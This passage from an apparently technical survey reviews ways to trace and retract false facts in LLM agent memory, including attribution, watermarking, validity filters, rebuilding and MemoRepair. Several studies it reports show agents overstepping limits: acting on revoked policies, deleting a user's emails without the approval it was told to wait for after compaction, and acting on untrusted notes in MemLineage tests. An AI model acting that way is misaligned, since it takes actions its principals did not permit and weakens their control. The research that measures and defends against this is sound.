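*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. When every agent in a team had an identical clone, all the leave-one-out scores fell to zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends AttriBoT with a rule that attributes a text to the model's training if no piece of the context has a positive score. If neither page scored above zero, this rule would wrongly attribute the licence to the model's training.

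NeuroTaint's probe has the same gap because it also neutralises sources one at a time. NeuroTaint's content tests would probably link note 3 to both pages, but they wouldn't show that either page is enough on its own.

Testing sources in groups reveals the dependence. In the table, 1 means that the entry would disappear and 0 that it would stay.

| Test | Note 3 (needs A or B) | Plan (needs A and C) |
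|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the other source | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average effect of adding a source, over every order in which the sources could be added. For note 3, adding the page has an effect of 1 if it comes before the changelog and 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is ½. This is better than the zero that leave-one-out gives. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found Shapley values more accurate than leave-one-out for choosing which parts of a context to keep, though leave-one-out was reasonable when computing time was short.

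However, the Shapley value does not show which items to retract. The page also scores ½ for the plan, because it makes the difference only if it arrives after the config file. Yet withdrawing the page should remove the plan and leave note 3. To identify the support sets, a developer needs the result for each group rather than an average over the groups.

How common such duplicates are depends on the material. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents such as financial reports. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the places the benchmark had marked. The researchers took questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly and hid first the marked places, then every known copy. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but failed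 after the second. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), and a language model did most of the annotation, although two people checked part of it.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it needs the fact, and which passage the model read. Hiding one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, and hiding every copy of the fact tests whether it needs the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. Deciding whether note 3 should stay doesn't require knowing this, since either page would support the note.

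Testing every group of sources is impossible for a long session, because forty sources already form 780 pairs and each further source doubles the number of possible groups. One way to save work is to find passages that state the same fact and remove them together. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on three models, hiding automatically detected copies achieved 78% of the effect of hiding all the annotated ones. Hiding every occurrence of a key phrase reduced correct answers at least as much, but it hid three times as much of the document, so some of that effect may have come from losing other information.

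For a particular retraction, the developer can avoid most of these tests by removing everything withdrawn so far and checking each entry once. If only the web page is gone, note 3 correctly survives. If she later withdraws the changelog too, she tests the note without either page, and it fails. She has to check the entries in the order the agent wrote them, so that a false note is removed before she tests the plan based on it. She also can't store the earlier result as "neither page influenced note 3" and reuse it, because that record would cause a leak once both pages were gone.

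### MemMark

All these methods need at least a log of what the model read. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which only the memory is left, for example after someone has copied it or deleted the logs. Anyone who controls the memory could rewrite an ordinary provenance field, so MemMark hides a signal in the memory system's choices.

A memory system can often store something in several equally good ways. It can update one existing item or another, link the new item to different neighbours, or word the same fact differently. MemMark has the model propose four options and give each a weight. A secret key then determines the choice, but each option still comes up as often as its weight implies. Someone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the stored choices match.

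Each choice hides about one bit, and many choices together form a 40-bit code that identifies the owner. In tests on two memory systems, one of them Graphiti, Zhang and colleagues recovered the whole code from the final memory. With a wrong key, they recovered only 15% of the bits. Question-answering scores barely changed. The check relies on extra data that MemMark stores with each memory, so it doesn't work from the wording alone.

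Edits weaken the signal. On the other memory system, A-MEM, recovery averaged 90% after mild changes to the content and 47% after strong ones. Deleting entries left the remaining memories fully verifiable, so the owner could still check them after a retraction that rewrote none of them.

MemMark traces who wrote a memory and can show that someone has changed it since, but it doesn't trace where a fact came from. For note 2, it could confirm that the developer's agent wrote the compatibility claim, but the signal doesn't identify the web page. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a successful check doesn't mean the content is true.

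The hidden code could in principle identify a source instead of an owner, but even a memory that involved all three kinds of choice would hold only about 3.5 bits on average, enough to distinguish about a dozen sources. The software would also need the source's identity when it wrote the memory, and it could then record that directly.

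## Checking validity at reading time, or rebuilding from the sources

Full logs, receipts and attribution are all meant to record which source led to which entry. Arguably, memory systems need something other than this record. A store could return only entries that are still valid, because a false note does little harm if no agent reads it. Or the developer could keep the raw sources, treat notes and summaries as disposable, and have the agent rewrite them when a source turns out to be false.

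Every reading passes through the store, so one validity check there covers every agent that uses it, and a developer can add the check without changing how the agents write. Rebuilding doesn't need links between entries, because if the agent writes everything again without the web page (A), nothing in the new memory can have been copied from that page.

### Stores that return revoked facts

When a newer fact contradicts an older one, many memory systems mark the old fact as invalid but keep it, so that someone can later look up what the agent believed on a given date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this soft revocation and tests whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the old fact.

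Five systems (Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, langmem and cognee) were loaded with an old company policy and its replacement. An agent then queried the store with an ordinary question and chose between a safe action and one that only the old policy allowed. In one scenario, the old policy allowed a software release after a single review. Nine scenarios and nine models gave 81 combinations, with ten trials of each.

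In the first set of tests, the researchers wrote the policies into the store themselves and made sure that any system keeping old facts had marked the old policy as outdated. Graphiti still returned it in all 81 combinations, ranked above its replacement, and the agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials. A filter that excluded marked records reduced that rate to zero.

Mem0 provides the clearest evidence that retrieval is the cause. By default it leaves out expired records, and the agents took no unsafe action in 810 trials. Shen and colleagues then changed one setting so that Mem0 also returned expired records, without changing the stored data. The rate of unsafe actions rose to 42.1%. Results got worse in 39 of the 81 combinations and better in none. A developer would have to turn this setting on for Mem0 to return expired records.

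Across Graphiti and this version of Mem0, telling the model to disregard superseded facts only lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 43.1% to 37.2%. The agent saw the text of both policies but no marks or dates, so it couldn't tell which one was superseded. The average also combines very different rates. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their instructions had no rule about it and in 12.9% when the instructions prohibited it, although the two groups used different scenarios.

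A filter also works only if outdated policies are marked, and often they weren't. In a second set of tests, the systems read plain text that contradicted the old policy and had to infer that it had been revoked. Mem0, langmem and cognee kept both policies and marked neither in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked the old policy in four scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't pass its marks on to the application, so the application can't filter on them.

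For such cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It first withholds every record that the store reports as revoked. When two of the remaining facts contradict each other, it withholds the older one. If the facts' ages can't be determined, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results to decide which fact to withhold. On a store without dates, that version withheld the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

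Where the store supplied marks, the guard did as well as the filter, as expected, since both read the same field. Without marks, its results were mixed:

- On Mem0, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials with the guard and 5 with the filter. With the changed setting, the figures were 0 and 24.
- On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315 out of 810.
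- On cognee and Graphiti, there were slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than with no defence (53 against 44, and 83 against 81).

The guard also withheld some current facts, such as 6 of 24 on Mem0 with the changed setting. So a reading-time check can also exclude too much, though the guard leaves the stored records intact.

### When the agent stores its own conclusion

The filter fails once an agent has acted on a revoked policy and saved its decision. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti. Whenever a first agent chose the unsafe action, the researchers stored its decision and gave new agents related tasks.

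When the decision was written as an explicit record, Graphiti treated it as current in all 356 runs. Although the filter removed the old policy, later agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first follow-up task and 83.1% on the third. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal processing instead, the system stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. With the filter on, agents then took the unsafe action in 7.5% of runs on the first task and 12.8% on the third. The rate of unsafe actions therefore depends heavily on how the application writes to memory, and an agent that deliberately keeps notes is closer to the worse case, explicit records.

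Adding a reviewing agent didn't help much. When the reviewer queried the same store with its own question, without seeing the first agent's proposal, it repeated the unsafe choice in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had made it. Even without the first agent's saved decision, it did so in 81.7%. Filtering what every agent read brought the rate to zero here, because no agent made the unsafe choice in the first place.

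### Nobody marked the plan

Shen and colleagues conclude that what is missing is "retrieval-time validity, not provenance". By provenance they mean a check on where a record came from, such as a digital signature. That check can't catch an outdated company policy, because the company did write it. They are right, but their argument doesn't apply to records of what an entry was derived from.

In the library example, suppose the developer marks the web page and note 2 as revoked. A filter now withholds both but still returns the upgrade plan, because nobody has marked the plan, just as Graphiti returned the agents' saved decisions. To withhold the plan, the store needs a record that the plan depends on note 2. Such a record is provenance in the sense used here. Tether, described earlier, follows recorded links to check whether a record is valid when the agent reads it.

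The guard doesn't close this gap, since a withdrawal leaves it with no newer fact to compare the plan against. Even a correction may not be enough. The guard treats two texts as contradictory if they share at least 45% of the shorter text's content words and show a sign of opposition, such as a negation in only one of them. Suppose the correction is "Version 3 does not run on Python 3.8". If numbers don't count as words, the plan ("Upgrade production to version 3") shares one of its three content words with the correction, so the guard returns the plan. Note 4 ("Version 3 is faster") shares one of its two content words, so the guard withholds it even though it is true. If numbers do count, the guard withholds both the plan and the note.

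### Looking for consequences at reading time

A language model might notice that a later event undermines the plan even though nobody has marked it. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply this idea to an agent that leaves a team of agents and returns after the others have changed the shared plans. They separate three relations that a memory system could easily confuse:

- Provenance identifies where a statement came from.
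- Invalidation identifies a later event that makes the statement unusable now.
- Support identifies what the agent's current task needs the statement for. (This differs from a support set, which lists what an entry rests on.)

After someone cancels a hotel booking, the confirmation still has a genuine source, so an agent can't tell from the source alone whether it may still use the confirmation.

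When the agent returns, TRACE first drops every entry that a recorded update has replaced or cancelled. A model then scans the events from the agent's absence for any that might undermine the remaining entries, and a second step checks each suspected pair of event and entry against the original observations. TRACE keeps a surviving entry only if the agent is allowed to see it, it is still current, it fits the task and it has a recorded source. If the kept entries don't cover what the task requires, TRACE either blocks the return or starts the agent with an empty memory.

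In the paper's example, an agent leaves an itinerary with an 8:00 pickup from the Sunrise Hotel. The team moves the booking to another hotel, but nobody cancels the pickup. TRACE connects the booking change to the pickup because the pickup names the old hotel. The upgrade plan is harder because it mentions neither Python nor the web page. A model given a correction might find the problem if it also sees that production runs Python 3.8. If it is told only that the page was unreliable, it can't connect the page to the plan without a recorded link.

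Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on STALE Type II, a set of cases in which a change affects an older fact without mentioning it. In one case, a user with a fixed bedtime of 10:30 p.m. takes an evening job and gets home after midnight. With a Qwen model as the agent, TRACE scored 52.3%, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative in the main comparison. Removing the search for undeclared consequences lowered its score by 25.8 points. TRACE had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark where updates replace old facts explicitly. This makes sense because ordinary marks already cover those cases.

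The search gets harder the longer the agent has been away. On a smaller set of the STALE cases, accuracy fell from 73.3% after the shortest absences to 43.3% after the longest, while token use doubled. CUPMem, a method that works out the consequences when it writes to memory, scored 80.6% on the same set, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. Working out dependencies at write time may therefore be more accurate, but it uses more tokens on facts that never change.

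### Noticing a change and repairing it

A memory can detect changes with less work by comparing version numbers. In MemShift, the benchmark in which a model infers facts about a person from calendars and messages, Xu and colleagues give each stored item a key. The key records how many events each of the item's inputs has received, which version of the user's definition applied and which model wrote the item. If any of these changes, the memory invalidates the item and has the model derive it again. This also catches changes that add no text to the record, such as when the user redefines "important contacts" to require more frequent meetings.

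The key is a small piece of provenance, since the memory has to record which inputs belong to which item. When Xu and colleagues exported a memory to another program without the keys, that program detected none of the later changes.

They also separate detection (noticing that an item may be wrong) from repair (producing the right new value). For the items whose correct value has changed, they write:

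accuracy = (1 − m)·r + m·a

Here m is the share of changed items that the memory fails to invalidate, r is the accuracy of the items it rederives, and a is the accuracy of the items it didn't invalidate. Detecting a changed item raises its expected accuracy by r − a, so detection helps only if the rederived values are more accurate than the ones the memory would otherwise have served.

Values rebuilt by a small model were often wrong. After users changed definitions, a memory without keys got 7.5% of the affected values right. A memory with keys detected nearly every change, but only 6.7% of the values were right after Qwen3.5-9B derived them again. When ordinary code recomputed them instead, all were right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, derived 91.8% of changed values correctly when given every relevant record, but needed up to 44,357 tokens for each value.

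These were mostly values that required counting or filtering many records, which small models do badly. When the model could read a fact directly from a record, its repairs were nearly as good as those of exact code. A developer who invalidates the upgrade plan should therefore consider how it will be replaced, since a weak model could produce another bad plan.

Keys also can't be too broad or too narrow. A broad key that covered a whole source, such as the calendar, missed almost no changes but invalidated over 99% of the unchanged items, which effectively meant rewriting the whole memory. A narrow key based on the records the model cited was more selective but missed many later changes.

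Xu and colleagues explain that a list of what the model read or cited when it wrote an item "is not a sound dependency set" and only approximates the true one. Even a full log of what the agent read can miss dependencies. If the agent notes that no open bug report affects version 3, the note also depends on reports that users have yet to file, which the log can't include. This matters less when a source is withdrawn, because the agent has already read that source.

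### Falling back on the raw log

An agent that keeps its raw sources can check its summaries against them. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which stores the full history as permanent pages of about 1,000 tokens and has a model write short summaries that link to the pages. The paper's motivating example is a summary that reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". If a user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent needs the original page to answer.

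For each question, TierMem retrieves summaries, and a small model called a router decides whether they contain enough detail. If not, TierMem reads the linked pages and, where necessary, searches the rest of the log. It can then save what it found as a new summary with its own links, though Zhu and colleagues turned this off for the main tests.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% correctly, compared with 75.5% using summaries alone and 87.3% always reading the raw log. It used 54% fewer input tokens than always reading the log, or about 46% fewer counting the router's own input. The router sent 39% of the questions to the log, including 71.7% of those that needed it.

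The links helped even though the raw text was available. When TierMem searched the log without them, its accuracy on the questions sent to the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. So this design also depends on provenance, which it uses to find the right page.

The router doesn't help with a false fact, because it tests whether a summary is detailed enough, not whether it is still valid. If the question is whether version 3 runs on Python 3.8, a summary stating that it does would pass this test, and the router would look no further. Even if the router checked the saved copy of the web page, it would find the same claim there. The developer would first have to exclude the page from the log and then use the links to find the summaries made from it.

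### Building the memory again

Rebuilding goes further and discards all the summaries. In the library example, the agent would reread the config file (C) and the changelog (B), and write notes 1, 3 and 4 again. With no evidence on whether version 3 works on Python 3.8, it should leave the question open. The new notes contain nothing from the web page, and rebuilding them doesn't depend on anyone having recorded the right links.

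The developer has to make the agent rebuild from outside sources only, because a session transcript includes the agent's own messages, and one of them may repeat the compatibility claim. The saved sources also include only what the agent chose to read, so a rebuild won't bring in a compatibility table that the agent skipped because of the web page.

Choudhary tested whether a rebuild could show what a retraction had changed. He built PolyGraph's cancer graph twice from the same papers, and once more without the retracted ones. He then counted the entries that appeared in one graph but not another.

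| Type of entry | Two builds from the same papers | First build against the build without retracted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,294 | 506 |
| Merged names | 236 | 54 |
| Links derived by rules | 25,826 | 5,647 |
| Summaries | 119 | 41 |
| All entries | 29,475 | 6,248 |

Rebuilding the graph from unchanged papers altered almost five times as many entries as removing the retracted papers did. The two builds from those unchanged papers had no summaries in common. A developer who compared a rebuild with the old graph would find tens of thousands of differences and couldn't tell which came from the retraction.

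This rules out tracing a false fact by comparing independent builds, but it doesn't show that a rebuilt graph is wrong. The comparison counts differences in content, so two accurate summaries of the same papers presumably count as different if the model worded them differently. A graph built without the retracted papers may be fine, and a developer who only wants a clean memory doesn't need to compare it with the old one.

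Rebuilding from the sources still has drawbacks. The model may miss a true claim that it found the first time, which amounts to over-deletion by chance. It may also reproduce a common falsehood from its training. Whoever checked the old entries would have to check the new ones.

Choudhary limits the result to pipelines like his, in which the model's wording is partly random. If every step were deterministic, two builds from the same papers would be identical, and any difference after a retraction would be due to the retraction. Making only some steps deterministic may not be enough. PolyGraph's rules always derive the same links from the same input, yet those links account for most of the differences between builds, because the rules multiply small variations in the claims and merged names that the model produced earlier.

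Caching removes much of the randomness by saving the model's answer to each prompt and reusing it when the same prompt comes up again. It probably also explains why the numbers in the retraction column are so much smaller. An entirely fresh third build should have differed from the first about as much as the second did. PolyGraph caches its model calls, so the third build most likely reused the answers for papers that hadn't changed.

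A cache can also preserve mistakes. During the study, a usage-limit notice was cached as if it were the model's answer, and PolyGraph reused it for 1,123 prompts. As a result, two builds extracted nothing, and one of them was nearly used as the second build in the comparison.

How much work a cache saves depends on what each prompt contains. PolyGraph's pipeline extracts claims from documents before it combines them, so removing one document leaves many of the prompts unchanged. In the library example, the web page was in the context for every call after note 1. Removing it changes all of those prompts, so the agent has to rewrite notes 3 and 4 even though they were correct. A full log would have marked the same entries, because a cache that matches on the whole prompt in effect records everything the model had read.

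## How much is lost through paraphrase and missing links

When an agent rewrites its notes, the record of where they came from can fail in three ways. The new text may no longer resemble the source, so a search for matching wording finds nothing. The record may still name the right sources but not show which sentence came from which. Or the link may disappear because the text passed through a file, a person or another agent that the recording software doesn't cover. The approaches differ in which of these failures affects them most.

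### Wording, precision and the link itself

Repeated rewriting loses both the wording and the facts of a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load fell on a car. After ten rounds through Thai, the report had a bus paying the fine, and after fifty it had the bus receiving compensation. On news articles, factual accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. Newer models probably drift more slowly, but each step still leaves less of the original to match for any method that compares texts. NeuroTaint's weakest results on TaintBench, for example, were on influences reworded over several steps.

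Paraphrase tends to remove a warning's exact wording more often than its meaning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether models that compress text for storage kept the warning that a claim was unverified. Qwen2.5-14B dropped the literal warning in 74% of cases and its meaning in 44%. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the literal warning in 100% and its meaning in 90%. A check for particular words will therefore overcount lost warnings.

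A link can also survive but lead to text that doesn't support the claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarizer that links every sentence to short source passages. The model may have misread a passage, or supplied the wrong name or date when it rewrote a claim to stand alone. The software may also have matched a quotation to another place where the same words occur.

The model can also merge two claims that aren't equivalent. Suppose the changelog (B) says version 3 drops Python 3.7, and the model merges this with the web page's (A) claim that version 3 runs on Python 3.8. The changelog would then appear to support note 2, so the note would stay in use after the developer withdrew the page. PolyGraph's flat receipts, which mixed the support for different sentences, leaked for a similar reason.

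Rewording can't damage a link that software stores apart from the text. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves this for one memory design. As long as every update carries valid identifiers and the archive keeps the original observations, each stored state can be traced to exactly its recorded sources, however inaccurate the summaries are.

The link between text and its source breaks when the text leaves the recorded channel, even if the wording stays the same. If the agent saves the upgrade plan with an ordinary shell command and reads the file a week later, the log shows a file as the source. If the developer retypes the plan in a new chat, the log shows a user message, which a system may well trust more than a web page. If a second agent receives the plan, the second agent's log shows a message from the first. Retracting the web page would reach the original plan but leave all three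 copies in use. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording later can't recover an origin that an earlier step discarded.

Ouyang and Hou tested such a gap on MemLineage. When an agent saved a derived note without declaring its untrusted parent, MemLineage treated the note as trusted and allowed the unwanted action. A stricter setting stopped the action by refusing sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parents. But it also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the agent was meant to act on a reminder the user had saved directly.

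A memory system could instead treat such notes as unknown. *FACTWASH* (2026), a checker for rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, marks a memory as uncheckable when it can't match it to its source, and never counts it as passing. Software could restore the link for files by recording which entry it wrote to which version of a file, but it can't do this when a person retypes the plan.

Ordinary programming errors can remove links too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two that developers found while turning a research memory system into a product. The code that merged stored lessons rebuilt each lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of the lesson's supports. The code also counted a support twice whenever the model repeated that support's number in a merge. In a system that retracts notes by counting their supports,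 a double count would keep a note in use after its only support was gone. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge and copy over unchanged any lesson the model leaves out.

### How much damage a few missing links do

MemoRepair, built by Zhao and colleagues, follows influence edges from a withdrawn item and disables every item it reaches. It leaves no leaks when the record of edges is complete. They then tested it with a small share of the edges missing.

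| Edges missing (p) | Affected entries still in use | Later actions that used withdrawn information | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 68.5% | 62.3% |

Zhao and colleagues describe this degradation as graceful and linear. It is close to linear until 2% of edges are missing, with about 17 percentage points of leaks for each point of missing edges, but the ratio falls to about 12 at 5%. "Graceful" seems generous when the system still uses a third of the affected entries with only 2% of edges missing.

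The last column comes from a simple calculation, not from the paper. Suppose a single chain of n links connects an entry to the withdrawn source, and each link is independently missing with probability p. The system reaches the entry only if all n links are present, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the entry leaks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 19, this formula comes within 2.5 percentage points of all four measurements.

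The close fit suggests that the software must record almost every link in a long chain. To keep leaks below 5% on a chain of 19 links, it could miss only about one link in 370. In the library example, three links lead from the web page to the first sentence of the summary (page to note 2, note 2 to plan, plan to sentence). With 5% of links missing, that sentence would leak 14% of the time.

But the fit doesn't prove that MemoRepair's chains had 19 links. The number of affected entries in its tests ranged from a few to tens, so the chains probably varied in length. An equal mixture of 10-link and 30-link chains would fit nearly as well, giving 9.4%, 17.8%, 31.9% and 59.3%. The formula also doesn't account for entries that the system can reach by more than one route. Kumar and colleagues measured a 17.2% leak rate with 5% of links missing, which corresponds to a chain of only three or four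 links. The leak rate evidently depends on how the entries in the record are linked, so neither result predicts the rate for another agent.

Real gaps probably also cluster. If the recorder doesn't cover shell commands, every entry that passes through a file via a shell command loses its link. Gaps near the source do the most harm. If the link from the web page to note 2 is missing, a retraction misses the note, the plan and the sentence, whereas a missing link from the plan to the sentence affects only the sentence.

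Random gaps do less damage to a full log of the context than to a record of direct support. The web page was still in the context when the agent wrote the plan, so the log links the page to the plan both directly and through note 2. If 5% of links are missing, the route through note 2 is broken 9.75% of the time, but both routes are broken only about 0.5% of the time. When a later session reads the plan without the page, the log has no direct link from the page to what that session writes.

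### Thresholds and the length of the chain

A system that weights its links can lose a label even when no link is missing. MemLineage drops the label wherever a link's weight is not above the threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou tested this on longer chains, using weights that fall at each step:

weight of link k = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.30, the label is kept through four links but lost at the fifth, so the last entry counts as trusted. A higher threshold lets more untrusted material through.

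| Links in the chain | Weight of the last link | Highest tested τ that kept the label | Limit stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 in one place, below 0.10 in another |

The stated limits don't all match the results. For one link, the label also survived at 0.50, and by the formula it would survive at any threshold below 0.90. For five links, 0.10 worked and 0.20 would have worked too. A developer who followed these limits would only be more cautious than necessary. The paper's warning that any threshold above 0.30 loses the label on the fifth link is more misleading, since readers could infer that 0.30 or 0.25 is safe, when both lose the label.

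A more serious limitation is that a script supplied the weights, so the test shows how the rule behaves but not how a real judge would score the links. MemLineage's judge compares each entry with its immediate parents, so a faithful paraphrase might score as high at the fifth step as at the first. In the configurations where weights didn't fall, the length of the chain made no difference. But a real judge can still make a mistake at any step. If it wrongly scored 5% of links below the threshold, and the errors were independent, 23% of five-link chains would lose the label.

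### What survives compaction

Long-running agents can't easily avoid compaction, a kind of rewriting that preserves some information better than the rest. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Claude could then answer 40% of questions about the facts. For the rest, it said it didn't have the information and never made up an answer. Compaction can therefore remove a false fact by accident.

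The upgrade plan would probably remain in the summaries longer than the fact behind it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information needed to continue the task when they write a summary, which doesn't necessarily include the rules for doing it properly.

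Like the instructions that get lost, a retraction such as "Don't rely on that web page" tells the agent what not to do. If a summary drops the warning but keeps a plan based on the page, the agent may carry out the plan. The developer should therefore store the retraction outside the context, as OpenClaw does with its list of forgotten sessions. The developer also has to deal with any files the agent wrote. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover lost information by rereading its files, and it could recover a false plan the same way.

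More is lost as an agent repeatedly summarizes its context, though not at a fixed rate. Salle and colleagues tested this on a programming benchmark whose task prompt includes three rules against cheating. An agent's first summary contained an average of 69% of the rules, the tenth 36% and the thirtieth 12%. If each summary had kept 69% of the rules in the one before, about 3% would have remained by the tenth. Differences between models probably explain part of this gap. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

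Zahn and Chana tracked 20 unusual project constraints, such as a ban on a popular caching tool, through three rounds of compaction. 91% remained after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. Because the second round lost far more than the first, a developer can't estimate the loss over many rounds by testing only one.

Storing important text separately helps a great deal, because summaries can drop it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to review an inbox but not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

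In a wider test, the compaction methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting but only 6.7% in another. When Wang and colleagues had a separate step extract the instructions and append them to each summary, more than 90% survived.

If a note's source or certainty has to stay in the text, its format affects how often it survives compression. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words and checked whether a claim marked as uncertain stayed marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of cases when it was in a labelled field and 14.4% when it was a remark in brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the remark longer didn't help. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore missing caveats to its notes before compression, but the final results didn't change because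 the compressor removed the caveats again.

These experiments tracked instructions and caveats, so they are only indirect evidence about links to sources. But they support a design in which code copies provenance from entry to entry, so the model never has to repeat it.

### How the approaches compare

Links recorded by code survive rewording best, provided the text stays in the recorded channel. A receipt is just as safe once code has stored it, but the model has to write a new one for each new entry and may leave out a source each time. Methods that infer influence afterwards become less reliable as the texts diverge. Rewording matters less for a validity check at reading time, which depends on marks, and for a rebuild, which starts from the sources.

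A fair comparison would test every method on the same agent sessions. Researchers could plant a false fact, have the agent rewrite it one, three and ten times, and pass some copies through files, users and other agents. People would then judge which entries were no longer supported. The table lists the most important measurement for each approach.

| Approach | What a rewriting step can lose | More likely error | Deciding measurement |
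|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything the model read | Nothing in the recorded channel; the whole link outside it | Over-deletion; leaks outside the channel | Share of flagged entries that still have support, and share of copies the log misses |
| Ask the model for a receipt | Any source the model leaves out, or the match between source and sentence | Leaks | Share of necessary sources still named after one, three and ten rewrites |
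| Infer influence afterwards | Shared wording first, then similarity of meaning | Leaks after heavy rewording; over-deletion among sources on the same topic | Share of real influences found after each number of rewrites, and false alarms on related sources |
| Check validity at reading time | The mark, when the agent draws a new conclusion | Leaks | Share of unmarked consequences that the check withholds |
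| Rebuild from the sources | No links, but true claims the model fails to find again | Over-deletion by chance | Share of sound entries that return, and of false ones that reappear |

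## Deleting or repairing what depended on the fact

Once a developer knows which entries depended on a false fact, she can delete them or have the agent repair them by rewriting them from the remaining evidence. Deletion is quick, and it keeps the false fact from affecting later work if her list is complete. But if she deletes an upgrade plan that relied on the fact, she still has to decide whether to upgrade. Repair can give her a corrected plan, though it takes more model calls and the new plan may also be wrong.

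### Withdrawing everything before repairing anything

Zhao and colleagues combine the two in MemoRepair (May 2026), which takes every affected entry out of use and then repairs those that are worth the cost. It handles deletions, corrections and migrations (changes to a tool's interface). Suppose the developer corrects the false web page (A) by replacing it with the library's official compatibility table, which states that version 3 needs Python 3.10. MemoRepair would proceed as follows:

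1. It follows the influence edges from A and withdraws everything it reaches, which here means notes 2 and 3, the plan and the summary.
2. It chooses a type of repair for each entry. If ordinary code produced the entry, MemoRepair runs the code again. A model rewrites summaries and procedures from the sources that remain. A skill stored in a model's weights needs further training. An entry with too little support left stays removed.
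3. It selects the repairs that are worth their cost, and never selects one without the others it needs. The new plan needs the new note 2, for example.
4. It carries out the selected repairs, prerequisites first, and validates each result.
5. It puts the entries that pass back into use. If a repair fails, that entry and everything that needs it stay withdrawn.

Withdrawing affected entries before repairing them matters because repairs take time. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the withdrawal, the process took about half as long, but every affected entry stayed in use until the repairs were finished. An agent could have started the upgrade while a model was still rewriting the plan.

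As in delete-and-rederive, the first step also withdraws note 3, on the licence, even though the changelog (B) still supports it. A model then has to write the note again. A system that stored support sets would have avoided that model call.

If the developer had deleted the web page without replacing it, nothing would support a new note 2, so the note would stay withdrawn. The plan would stay withdrawn too, because MemoRepair doesn't attempt a repair whose prerequisites it can't restore.

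### Choosing which repairs to make

MemoRepair gives each repair a value and a cost, and calculates its worth as the value minus a weight λ times the cost. It then looks for the set of repairs with the highest total worth, where the set must include every prerequisite of the repairs in it. The following example uses invented values and costs, with λ set to 0.3 as in the main experiments. It omits note 3, whose repair doesn't depend on the others.

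| Entry | Value | Cost | Worth | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | nothing else |
| Plan | 3 | 2 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | note 2 |
| Summary | 1 | 5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | the plan |

Note 2 isn't worth repairing on its own, but the plan can't be restored without it, and together they are worth 2.0. Adding the summary would lower the total to 1.5, so the summary stays withdrawn. MemoRepair would also repair the summary if λ were below 0.2, and would repair nothing if λ were above 0.8.

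Three entries in a chain allow only four sets, which anyone can compare by hand. A large memory has far too many, so MemoRepair turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist. It builds a network of one-way pipes between a start and an end:

- An entry with positive worth gets a pipe from the start, with a capacity equal to its worth. The plan's pipe has a capacity of 2.4.
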